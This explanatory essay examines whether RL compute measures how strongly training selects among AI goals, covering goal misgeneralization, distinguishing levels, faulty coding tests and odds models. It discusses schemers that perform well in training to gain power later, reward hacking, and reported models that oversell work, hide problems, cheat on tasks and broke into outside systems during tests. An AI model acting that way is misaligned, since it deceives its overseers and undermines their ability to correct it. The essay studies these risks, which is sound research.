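# Reward Distinguishability and RL Compute in the Selection of AI Goals

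## Background on reinforcement learning, goals and compute

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rated behaviour more common. Companies that build large language models use RL after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what these models now do as agents depends on RL, such as writing and testing software or working through long tasks on a computer.

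RL also affects which goals a model ends up with, and people who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how. Reward can favour one goal over another only if the two earn different scores somewhere in training, and even an enormous RL run may not contain any situation where they do. This is a problem for the common intuition that a bigger run selects more strongly, and that the amount of compute used for RL therefore indicates how far training has narrowed the possible goals.

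### How reinforcement learning works

RL trains a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the system has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the neural network. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and its actions are pieces of text, which can be as short as a single token (a word or part of a word). An *environment* supplies the task and responds to the actions. For a coding model, this might be a collection of program files, an instruction to fix a bug, and a set of automatic tests. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and its score is the *reward*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the notion of an environment "somewhat contrived" for language models, which often just write an answer and receive a score from a checking program or a second model.

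Most current methods for language models belong to the policy-gradient family, which repeats a short loop. The policy attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward. Then the algorithm changes the weights according to a rule of this form:

θ ← θ + η · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) · ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here θ is the weights, τᵢ is the i-th episode, Rᵢ is its reward, and π(τᵢ) is the probability the policy gave to the actions in that episode. The gradient, ∇ log π(τᵢ), is the direction to move the weights to make those actions more likely. The step size η sets how far to move, and b is a baseline, typically the average reward of comparable attempts. Suppose a model tries one problem eight times, and two attempts earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. The baseline is 0.25, so the update multiplies the gradient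 by 0.75 for each success, which raises its probability, and by −0.25 for each failure, which lowers it. The updated policy then produces the next batch. Practical algorithms use the same loop with refinements, such as a limit on how far one update may move the policy.

The reward in this rule depends on what happened in the episode, not on the considerations inside the network that led to it, and the policy need not observe the reward. For this reason, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* distinguishes a policy's goals from the reward function that trained it. Reward shapes the goals, but they also depend on the internal representations the policy has learned.

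### Goals, proxies and misgeneralization

Ascribing a goal to a trained system means giving a compact description that predicts what the system will do in new situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from December 2025, takes this view of what it calls motivations. It treats them as a model of how inputs lead to outputs and does not assume any goal-shaped mechanism inside the network. Any behaviour fits a long enough list of tiny goals, one for each context, so an ascription is useful when it is short and predicts unfamiliar cases correctly. It may also hold only within limits. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, points out that people pursue one set of aims at work and another among friends, and that a system's goals could likewise be stable across familiar circumstances and unpredictable beyond them.

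Two different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a father teaches his daughter to cross the road when the pedestrian light is green, and praises her when she gets it right. Everybody at the crossing near their home waits for green, so she may learn to cross on green, which is the *intended goal*, or she may learn to cross when other people do. The latter is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that produces the same or nearly the same behaviour in most of the training, but not everywhere. If she has learned the proxy and the family visits a city where pedestrians ignore the lights, she follows the crowd into the road, walking as capably as before. This is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations that training did not cover well. The definition requires competence, so tripping on the kerb would be a different kind of failure.

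AI systems can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. Kokotajlo describes a small neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always towards the top right. When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of to the coin that was usually there.

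### What RL compute consists of

RL compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer spends on generating episodes and updating the model. It grows with the number of episodes, their length, the size of the model, and the number of times the algorithm uses each episode for an update. As a rule of thumb, a network of the usual kind needs about 2 operations per parameter to produce a token and about 6 to learn from one, since learning means running the network forwards and then working backwards through it. That gives a rough formula:

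RL compute ≈ episodes × tokens per episode × parameters × (2 + 6 × update passes)

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a million episodes of 5,000 tokens each, with a single update pass, takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If each update step uses 1,000 episodes, the run has 1,000 steps. The formula doesn't depend on what the episodes contain, so the total is the same whether the model attempts a million different tasks once each or ten thousand tasks a hundred times each.

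### Schemers, reward-seekers and slack

Much of the interest in how strongly RL selects among goals comes from concern about *schemers*, AIs that perform well in training as a means to gain power later for some other goal. Carlsmith (2023) examined this possibility in *Scheming AIs*. A *reward-seeker*, by contrast, aims at reward, or at scoring well, for its own sake. The two may behave identically in training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that near-identical training behaviour can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment", depending on the motive. If developers credibly offer high reward for some harmful act, as a test, a reward-seeker has every reason to accept, while a schemer has reason to refuse and protect its chances of deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* accordingly treats systems that care about performing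 well in training and evaluation as dangerous, but notably safer in many ways than classic schemers.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would scheme if developers used standard methods to train it on diverse, long, real-world tasks, and if it were goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than human level. The main argument for concern is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would give a system reason to perform well, whereas the non-scheming goals that produce good performance are much more specific. Training that selects one of the high-performing goals might therefore produce a schemer.

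Carlsmith replies that counting candidate goals neglects how strongly training selects among them. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, which may slightly reduce its reward. And until a model understands that it is in training, nothing stops training from penalising a scheming-type goal whenever that goal leads the model to give up reward. Whether these losses eliminate schemers depends on how sensitive training is to small differences in reward. The more sensitive someone thinks training is, the more easily they can dismiss the count of goals.

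In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith uses *slack* to mean the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. The paper compares two firms. One has little slack and dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind, so the remaining staff think about little besides profit. The other has a lot of slack, and its employees drink martinis at lunch, pursue their own projects, and only occasionally need to bring in money. If a certain kind of model would earn less reward than it could, that is a strong reason to expect training not to produce it when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high. For instance, a model trained to help scientists might develop a general curiosity, but low slack makes this less likely because curiosity sometimes leads away from the most helpful action.

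Carlsmith says he has no precise definition of slack and that the idea may be misleading. He leans towards wanting less of it, because that gives more confidence about what sort of model training will produce. He is wary of hoping that a process with more slack will happen to deviate towards good behaviour. He also thinks developers may be able to control slack, for example by training longer and on more data.

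### Why compute looks like a measure of selection strength

More compute allows the policy-gradient loop to run for longer, and because its updates compound, a small advantage in reward can become decisive. Suppose two tendencies compete within one policy, and one earns 0.01 more reward on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an idealised version of the update, which uses exact averages in place of random samples, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the better tendency by e^(ηδ), where η is the step size and δ is the difference in reward. With a step size of 0.1, that factor is only about 1.001, but ten thousand steps multiply the odds by about 22,000. Real runs are noisy and do not follow this curve, but the calculation helps explain why a longer run seems to leave less room for tendencies that earn slightly less reward.

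More episodes also give a model more chances to discover behaviour that gets rewarded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish RL without certain forms of *reward hacking*, meaning ways of collecting reward without doing the task as intended, because they never tried them during training. The same post predicts that the influence of pretraining will shrink as developers optimise behaviour harder, for instance with more RL. Kokotajlo argues that a goal that only very rarely conflicts with reward may survive, because training has a finite number of steps. Lambert, writing more about practice than about goals, describes RL as "a very strong optimizer" that extracts whatever increase in reward the environment allows. Developers can count operations but cannot yet identify a network's goals by inspecting it, so total RL compute is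 an obvious measure to use.

Several writers have factored the amount of RL into their estimates of misalignment, but they do not all agree on what it implies. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a November 2025 post, gives a probability of about 15% for scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold (its author might have guessed 25% in 2022). Part of the reason is that the kind of RL used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, teaches a model rather little. The author thinks R1 was probably trying as hard as it could at mathematics after 10 of its roughly 10,000 training steps, and spent the rest learning better techniques. The mostly benign habits of reasoning that the model absorbed from human text should therefore remain. But the post also gives a 75% chance that this much RL would fail to remove scheming from a model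 that began with it, even under a mild penalty for long answers.

One commenter disputed the reassuring part of this, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how its work would be graded, and did this much more as RL went on. The post's author replied that the examples came from environments with prompts that pointed towards such behaviour. If so, the choice of environments explains part of the behaviour, along with the length of training.

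*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that leading models often oversell their work, play down problems and sometimes cheat on hard tasks. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to poor incentives in RL, where graders cannot easily check the work and so reward the appearance of success. He argues that the same cause could lead to scheming, because companies also choose among training methods by how well the resulting models behave in use. A model that games its training and looks good everywhere else does well on both counts, and a schemer is one such model. More RL of this kind would presumably reinforce the gaming, but the argument depends on faulty scoring and would also apply to a small run.

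*We need to RL less*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, is the plainest statement of the view that the amount of RL is to blame. It hypothesizes that developers push so hard for programming and similar skills that they leave no room for a model's better dispositions, and the model becomes obsessed with whatever the grader will accept. The post cites a handful of striking incidents, including models that broke into outside companies' systems during tests, but no experiment that varies the amount of RL while holding the tasks fixed. Despite its title, it proposes training on easier tasks, which a model solves in about four tries on average. This changes which episodes a run contains but does not necessarily make the run smaller. In a 2024 discussion, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level*, one participant noted that a developer who cuts RL drastically may need a much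 smarter model to get the same usefulness.

Carlsmith's own account of slack gives a reason to doubt whether more compute selects harder among goals or only among behaviours. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that pursues anything gold earns exactly as much reward as one that pursues gold coins. Tighter training will remove models that sometimes pursue red things or waste time before setting off, but it can still settle on either of the two gold-collectors. Carlsmith mentions training longer and training on more data together, and both use more compute, but they differ here. Extra steps on the same environments show the model more coins, while new data might include some other gold object.

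## When a training episode separates two goals

Suppose a developer adds a gold cup to Carlsmith's coin-collecting environments. The cup affects which goal training favours only if the model that pursues anything gold earns less reward because of it than the model that pursues gold coins. If the cup lies beside the path and takes no time to pick up, both models still earn the same reward. If it lies at the far end of the room, the model that pursues anything gold may walk over to it and reach the coins late, or not at all.

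Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this idea exactly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In each situation, they compare the best behaviour for the proxy goal with the best behaviour for the intended goal.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

A situation in this framework is a *level*, as in a video game. In a maze, the level fixes the walls, the agent's starting position and the position of every object. An episode is one attempt at a level. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The score of a policy π in a level θ under a goal R is the total reward it can expect:

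Vᴿ(π; θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward that R assigns at step t, and E is the average over chance events and the policy's random choices. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Let R be the intended goal and P the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

argmax Vᴾ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax Vᴿ(π; θ)

Each argmax is the set of policies that score highest under that goal, and ⊆ means that the second set contains all of the first. So every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.

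A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy π* that is optimal for the proxy satisfies

Vᴿ(π*; θ) < max Vᴿ(π; θ) − C

Such a policy scores more than C below the best possible score under the intended goal. This shortfall is its *regret* in that level. If C is 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. If C is higher, levels where pursuing the proxy produces some regret, but no more than C, belong to neither class.

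### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In the simplest example, a simulated mouse moves through a maze on a 13-by-13 grid, one square at a time. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, while the proxy gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner. Training rewards the mouse only for reaching the cheese, which is usually in that corner. An episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps.

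If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, the best possible score is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the cheese ten steps away, that is about 0.91. The table classifies four layouts, and the cheese is ten steps away in each one where the mouse can reach it.

| Layout | Best behaviour for the corner goal | Lowest cheese score among policies that are best for the corner | Best possible cheese score | Class |
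|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is in the corner | Take the shortest path to the corner | 0.91 | 0.91 | Non-distinguishing |
| The cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse can reach the corner without touching it | Go to the corner, then do anything | 0 | 0.91 | Distinguishing |
| The cheese blocks the only corridor to the corner | Anything at all | 0 | 0.91 | Distinguishing |
| Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, but not from the corner | Go to the corner, then do anything | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |

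The third layout distinguishes the two goals because the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner and reaching it ends the episode, so the mouse can never get to the corner. Every policy scores zero on the proxy, which makes every policy optimal for it, including one that never moves. If episodes continued after the mouse reached the cheese, the best route to the corner would also be the best route to the cheese, and the maze would be non-distinguishing.

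In the fourth layout, no policy can earn any reward, so a policy that seeks the corner does as well as one that seeks the cheese, even though the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate mazes by giving each square a 25% chance of being a wall, and some of the mazes they intend to be distinguishing have this problem. Moving the cheese away from the corner therefore doesn't always make a level distinguishing.

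The threshold C matters when the cheese is far away. At 60 steps, the best possible score is about 0.55, so a mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of the same amount. With C set to 0.6, this maze belongs to neither class, while the ten-step mazes in the second and third rows still count as distinguishing.

Some environments are harder to divide into distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. In another of the same team's mazes, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and the reward comes only from chests. A mouse with the proxy goal also values keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, it collects keys earlier than it should but still opens chests, so it loses little reward. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can never use. Because the exact answer depends on where the keys and chests are, the researchers treat the first kind of level as approximately non-distinguishing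 and the second as mostly distinguishing.

### Direction, ties and pairs of goals

The definition is asymmetric because it is meant to identify levels where training on the intended reward can discourage the proxy. If the goals are swapped in the maze with the unreachable cheese, the developers want the mouse to go to the corner and worry that it might pursue cheese instead. No policy can reach the cheese, so every policy is optimal for the cheese goal, including those that never go near the corner. The swap therefore makes a non-distinguishing maze distinguishing.

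The full name for a distinguishing level is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", with "possibly" included because several policies may be optimal for the proxy, and perhaps only some of them lose reward. Suppose the corner lies on the shortest path to the cheese. One mouse visits the corner, then collects the cheese without wasting a step. Another visits the corner and stays there. Both pursue the corner perfectly, but only the second loses reward. Whether such a level penalises a particular system depends on what that system does once it can gain nothing more from pursuing the proxy.

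A level is distinguishing only for a given pair of goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use mazes that contain both cheese and a dish, with the dish as the proxy goal. If the cheese and the dish share a square in the middle of the maze, the level distinguishes the cheese from the corner but not from the dish. Similarly, Carlsmith's developer could use a gold cup to separate gold coins from gold objects in general, but not from coins in general. The number of separating episodes in a training run therefore depends on the pair of goals being compared.

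### Near agreement and exact agreement

For a given pair of goals, the *separating share*, α, is the fraction of training episodes set in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write β for the same fraction in deployment, and assume that all other levels are non-distinguishing. They focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy can then lose almost no reward in training but a lot in deployment.

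The cost in training is easy to bound. Scale the rewards so that every score lies between 0 and 1, and consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the other levels, and it cannot lose more than 1 in any level. So, as long as α is above 0,

αC < average loss in training ≤ α

If α is 0.01 and C is 0.5, the policy's average score is between 0.005 and 0.01 below the best possible. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it may stop at this one whenever α is no greater than ε. In deployment, the same policy loses more than βC on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this, but the theorem establishes only that goal misgeneralization is possible. How likely it is depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it settle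 on one solution over another when both earn the same reward. The theorem does not account for this bias. In their grid-world experiments, standard training produced the proxy behaviour when α was low enough.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the case where two goals agree exactly. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including on matters that its developers cannot check. Training is *ambiguous* between two objectives, U and U′, if for every distribution σ in the training set,

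argmax E[U | π, σ] = argmax E[U′ | π, σ]

A distribution σ sets the probabilities of events in the environment, and E[U | π, σ] is the expected score of policy π under U and σ. Both objectives must have the same set of optimal policies in all the conditions that training covers.

One example from Friedl and colleagues is a system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, then giving the correct label and giving the label the engineer would give are both optimal. The two goals diverge on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Ambiguity would be harmless if the goals never diverged, so Friedl and colleagues also define when two objectives, U and U′, diverge substantially. They do so if, in some conditions, every policy that is optimal for U′ is far from optimal for U.

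Ambiguity requires the two goals to have the same set of optimal policies, while a non-distinguishing level requires only that one set contain the other. If every maze in a training run has unreachable cheese and a reachable corner, every policy is optimal for the cheese but only some are optimal for the corner, so the training is not ambiguous in the sense of Friedl and colleagues. Reward still cannot discourage a policy from pursuing the corner, because every policy receives zero reward. The weaker condition is therefore enough to prevent reward from removing a proxy.

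Better optimisation can rule out a proxy that only nearly agrees with the intended goal. If the proxy lowers the average score by at least 0.005, a process that always gets within 0.001 of the best score cannot select it. But if the two goals agree exactly, the proxy scores just as well, and even a perfect optimiser may end up with it. An impossibility theorem in the same paper is based on this.

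Both definitions compare only the best behaviour under each goal, but a system that is still learning doesn't behave optimally. Suppose one goal gives a coding model partial credit for each test its program passes, and another gives credit only if the program passes them all. If a perfect program is possible, both goals have the same optimal policies. But they rank programs that fail some tests differently, and a model that can't yet solve the whole task might focus on the easy tests under the first goal and attempt a riskier complete solution under the second. Reward could therefore separate these goals early in training, even though the training is formally ambiguous between them.

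### Sampling and differences between attempts

A distinguishing level can affect training only if the run includes it. If each episode has probability α of separating the two goals, a run of N episodes has a (1 − α)ᴺ chance of containing no separating episode. When α is 1 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in any distinguishing levels they identify. They suggest that if developers have only non-distinguishing levels to use before deployment, other approaches may be necessary, such as a system that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

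The attempts at a level also have to differ in reward, because a policy-gradient update compares each attempt's reward with a baseline. If the mouse heads for the corner in all eight attempts at a maze with the cheese elsewhere, every attempt earns 0, the baseline is also 0, and the update leaves the policy unchanged. The mouse has to reach the cheese by chance at least once before training can reinforce pursuing it.

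### Separation that rewards the wrong goal

So far, R has stood both for the goal that developers intend and for the reward that training pays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Let T be the reward that training actually pays. The direction in which a level pushes then depends on the difference

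Vᵀ(intended; θ) − Vᵀ(proxy; θ)

where the two terms are the scores of a policy that acts on the intended goal and one that acts on the proxy. A positive difference favours the intended goal, a negative difference favours the proxy, and a difference of zero favours neither. If 1% of episodes favour the intended goal by 0.5, and another 2% favour the proxy by 0.5, the proxy earns 0.005 more on average. The two goals earn different rewards in 3% of episodes, but training still pushes the wrong way.

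For example, a function's specification might require it to return 4 when its input is 2, while the test expects 5. A program that follows the specification fails this test, but one with a special case for that input passes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how readily language models exploit faulty tests, creates such conflicts by changing the expected value in an existing test. Training on such a task would separate the goal of following the specification from the goal of passing the tests, and it would reward passing the tests.

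Real training tasks contain similar conflicts by accident. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training AI systems to repair software. Each task gives the system a code repository and an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The system earns a reward of 1 if its patch passes a set of hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they can include requirements that nobody could infer from the issue. The auditors used two families of language models to look for such requirements, and counted an error only when the tests rejected a working alternative fix that followed the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes.

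One of these tasks comes from pandas, a data analysis library. The issue is a request to phase out a certain kind of input. It doesn't specify the wording of the warning to users, but the hidden test accepts only the exact sentence from the project's own fix. In one group of eight training attempts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, and four others failed only this test. The update therefore favoured reproducing the project's text over resolving the issue. In a task from another library, moto, the tests required a second feature not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts, 30 did what the issue described and earned nothing, and the only attempt that earned a reward went beyond it. Neither case shows that the model had a goal of imitating the original programmers, but if it had, reward would have favoured that goal over the intended one.

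Tests can also be too lenient. If a correct patch and a patch that breaks some untested feature both earn 1, reward no longer separates fixing the problem from passing the tests. If the wrong patch is easier to find, a system with the proxy goal of passing the tests will earn that reward more often than one that aims to fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 26% of the distinct passing patches on their audited tasks were wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes reward hacking as a special case of this error, in which the system actively exploits a weakness in the scoring.

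The practical effect depends on how often attempts at the faulty tasks differ in reward. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs on the original tasks, the faulty tasks that the model had never solved before training made up 11% of all groups of attempts but less than 1% of the groups in which rewards differed, so they had almost no influence. The faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up about a fifth of the groups in which rewards differed. Training on audited tasks of matched difficulty raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks of new tasks. These benchmarks measure coding skill, so it is unclear whether the models' goals changed too.

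*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found less of an effect in a smaller experiment. It compared a lenient set of tests with a stricter one, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in five 400-step runs for each set. The lenient tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but made no measurable difference on problems outside the training set. According to the paper, faulty tests accept the same wrong programs every time, whereas most analyses of unreliable rewards assume random errors.

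Consistent errors matter for goals because a system can learn to predict them. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator whose mistakes in training are predictable enough that the system's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. The system earns reward when its answer matches the verdict, so any system that is optimal in training must give the answer it expects the evaluator to believe, even when it believes a different one. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because the truth may still be the best guess about the verdict. The proof applies only to optimal systems, and real systems fall short of that. But when scoring errors are predictable, the closer training brings a system to the optimum, the less often it can give an honest answer that it expects the evaluator to reject.

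## Why repeating the same episodes cannot choose between matching goals

In Carlsmith's original environments, coins are the only gold objects. Training there for ten times as long uses ten times as much compute but adds no episodes that distinguish the goal of collecting gold coins from the goal of collecting anything gold. Each step in the argument that reward cannot favor one of these goals over the other depends on a condition that real training may not fully meet.

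### The argument step by step

Reward depends on behaviour, so two systems that do the same things in an episode receive the same reward, even if their goals differ. Developers could tell them apart by also scoring what happens inside the network, which *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls white-box selection. The post warns that methods for reading a network's computations might not stay reliable once training optimises against them.

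If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training episode, they earn the same reward in every episode. The behaviour must match throughout training, including in the system's early, clumsy attempts. This is a stronger condition than a run of non-distinguishing levels, which concerns only the best behaviour under each goal. For example, the goals of earning partial credit and all-or-nothing credit for passing tests are both best met by a perfect program, but they can earn different rewards before the model can write one.

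Equal rewards give the update rule no reason to change the balance between the goals. Suppose a system acts on the intended goal with probability p in each episode, and on the proxy otherwise. If both goals give every possible course of action τ the same probability, π(τ), then the system as a whole takes τ with probability

pπ(τ) + (1 − p)π(τ) = π(τ)

A policy-gradient update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Changing p does not affect how likely any behaviour is, so the update leaves p unchanged in every episode, not just on average.

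When a model names its goal in its written reasoning, the two goals produce different text, and a lucky success can reinforce whichever goal the model happened to mention. If the rewards are equal on average, these updates have no consistent direction, so p may drift, but reward does not select between the goals.

Running more episodes only adds more updates of the same kind. If two goals match throughout a fixed set of environments, reward gives neither an advantage on average, whether training runs for a thousand episodes or a billion.

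### What equal reward leaves open

When two goals are equally rewarded, a learner's inductive bias and the order in which it learned things can each still favour one of them quite consistently. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tries to predict from an agent's training history which of two objects it will pursue in an unfamiliar environment.

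The goal may also change as training continues. The calculation above treats p as a separate quantity, but in a real network the same weights affect many things, and an update that makes the model faster at collecting coins may also change what it would do on seeing a gold cup. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes another possibility, in which a schemer that only needs to earn reward during training might gradually lose its other tendencies through disuse and become a reward-seeker. A longer run would allow more time for this, so it could produce a different goal from a shorter run even though the two goals earn the same reward throughout.

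More compute can also make the system more capable without determining what it will use its capabilities for. Friedl and colleagues discuss Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it performs well across a sufficiently wide range of conditions. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. A model that pursues anything gold could therefore learn to represent the rooms it searches more accurately, and would still go to the first gold cup it saw.

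### A model with two policies

A simple model shows how the amount of training and the separating share, α, combine. Suppose that one policy acts on the intended goal and another on the proxy, and that training shifts the odds between them. In each separating episode, the policy with the intended goal earns Δ more reward. In all other episodes they earn the same. If each episode changes the logarithm of the odds by the learning rate η times the difference in reward, then after N episodes

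ln(odds for the intended goal) = ln(starting odds) + ηNαΔ

This is the idealised update from the background section, with αΔ as the average difference in reward. Suppose η is 0.01, Δ is 1, and the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of the proxy. Each separating episode shifts the log-odds by 0.01, and ln(100) is about 4.6, so the odds become even after about 460 separating episodes.

| Separating share α | Episodes needed for even odds | Odds after 1 million episodes |
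|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 46,000 | More than 10⁴¹ to 1 for the intended goal |
| 0.01% | About 4.6 million | About 37 to 1 for the proxy |
| 0 | No number is enough | 100 to 1 for the proxy |

The million-episode runs in the last column all use the same compute, if their episodes are equally long and their models equally large. They differ in how much of that compute goes into separating episodes. As long as α is above zero, a developer can compensate for a share a hundred times smaller by training a hundred times longer. The starting odds matter much less. If they were 10,000 to 1 in favor of the proxy, the number of separating episodes needed would only double, to about 920.

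If the scoring is faulty and Δ is negative, the same formula pushes the odds towards the proxy, and a longer run pushes them further. A large but rare loss can also have the same effect as a small but constant one. For example, losing 0.0001 in every episode is equivalent to losing 1 in one episode out of 10,000. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning may slightly reduce its reward. In this model, a long enough run could remove the schemer if its reward is even slightly lower in every episode, but no run could do so if the reduction is exactly zero.

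A developer can lengthen a run by generating new episodes instead of repeating old ones. Suppose that 0.01% of the mazes from some generator are separating. A developer who draws a fresh maze for each of 4.6 million episodes will train on about 460 separating ones. Another developer draws 1,000 mazes from the same generator and reuses them for all 4.6 million episodes. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 is separating, in which case the training leaves the odds at 100 to 1.

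These numbers are illustrative and come from a greatly simplified model. It allows only two policies, whereas a real system might combine many goals or have none that is easy to describe. It also ignores the noise in real updates and assumes that a separating episode shifts the odds by the same amount however rarely the system acts on the intended goal. If the log-odds were a single adjustable weight and training followed the plain policy-gradient rule, the average shift would be ηΔp(1 − p). With p at about 0.01, the system would seldom try the intended behaviour, so training would have little to reinforce. Reaching even odds would take about 10,900 separating episodes instead of 460, and would still be impossible at α = 0.

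The reward gap may also change during training. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a related model, divides a system's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to earn reward and those in which it doesn't. Both kinds can improve with practice, so one kind may lose an early advantage before it becomes common. The post lists several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that there are only two kinds of attempt and that a single number can represent the tendency to seek reward.

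A fixed environment set gives us a particular reason to expect the gap to close. If the run shows one room with a distant gold cup thousands of times, a model that pursues anything gold could learn to ignore the cup in that room and earn full reward without giving up its broader goal. Suppose this learning halves the gap after every 200 separating episodes. The log-odds can then shift by at most about 2.9 in total, and the odds settle at around 5.6 to 1 for the proxy. More repetition then has no effect, even though α was above zero when training began.

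Some training methods limit the shift in another way, by penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the penalty has strength λ, the best policy for a given prompt gives each response y a probability proportional to

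π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model and r(y) is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two responses with equal reward keep exactly the odds they had at the start. If one earns Δ more, its odds improve by a factor of e^(Δ/λ), however long training continues. With Δ equal to 1, overcoming odds of 100 to 1 requires λ to be below about 0.22.

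According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks, though practical algorithms only approximate the objective behind it. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which a real run may not reach. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the Bayesian comparison more loosely. It concludes that a prediction about an AI's motivations should weigh the prior together with the effect of reward, so the motivation that reward favours most is not necessarily the most likely one.

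### How a proxy can count as near-optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular learning rule. They suppose only that training returns some policy whose average score is within an optimisation error, ε, of the best possible. With the rewards scaled as before, their Theorem 1 is:

If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that is near-optimal in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where it scores more than βC below the best possible score under the intended goal.

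As before, β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment, and C is the reward an agent can lose in each of them by pursuing the proxy.

The proof constructs such a policy level by level. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C under the intended goal. Such behaviour exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, the policy follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy, which is then also optimal for the intended goal. A single policy can combine these behaviours because it can observe which level it is in. The bounds from the previous section then give this policy an average loss of at most α in training and more than βC in deployment.

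For a fixed set of levels and goals, more compute can affect this result only by shrinking ε. The constructed policy loses more than αC on average in training, so it stops being near-optimal once ε falls to αC. If C is 0.5, that threshold is 0.005 when α is 1% and 0.00005 when α is 0.01%. If α is 0, however, the policy remains near-optimal even when ε is 0.

The compute required depends on how quickly the error falls, which the theorem does not specify. If ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of training, a separating share that is a hundred times smaller requires a run a hundred times longer, as in the two-policy model. If ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, the run has to be ten thousand times longer. The error may also stop falling, for instance if the mouse never finds the cheese in a separating maze and so has no reward to learn from. Abdel Sadek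 and colleagues found that substantially longer training slightly increased robustness to the proxy in one of their three grid-world environments, which fits the idea that compute has some effect when α is positive.

Excluding this policy does not exclude every policy that sometimes pursues the proxy. Suppose α is 10% and ε is 1%. A policy that pursues the proxy in one-tenth of the distinguishing levels, and the intended goal everywhere else, loses at most 1% on average, so it can still count as near-optimal. If those levels are common in deployment, it may do as much harm as a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. An average score over the whole run can hide this failure.

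### The same limit in inverse reinforcement learning

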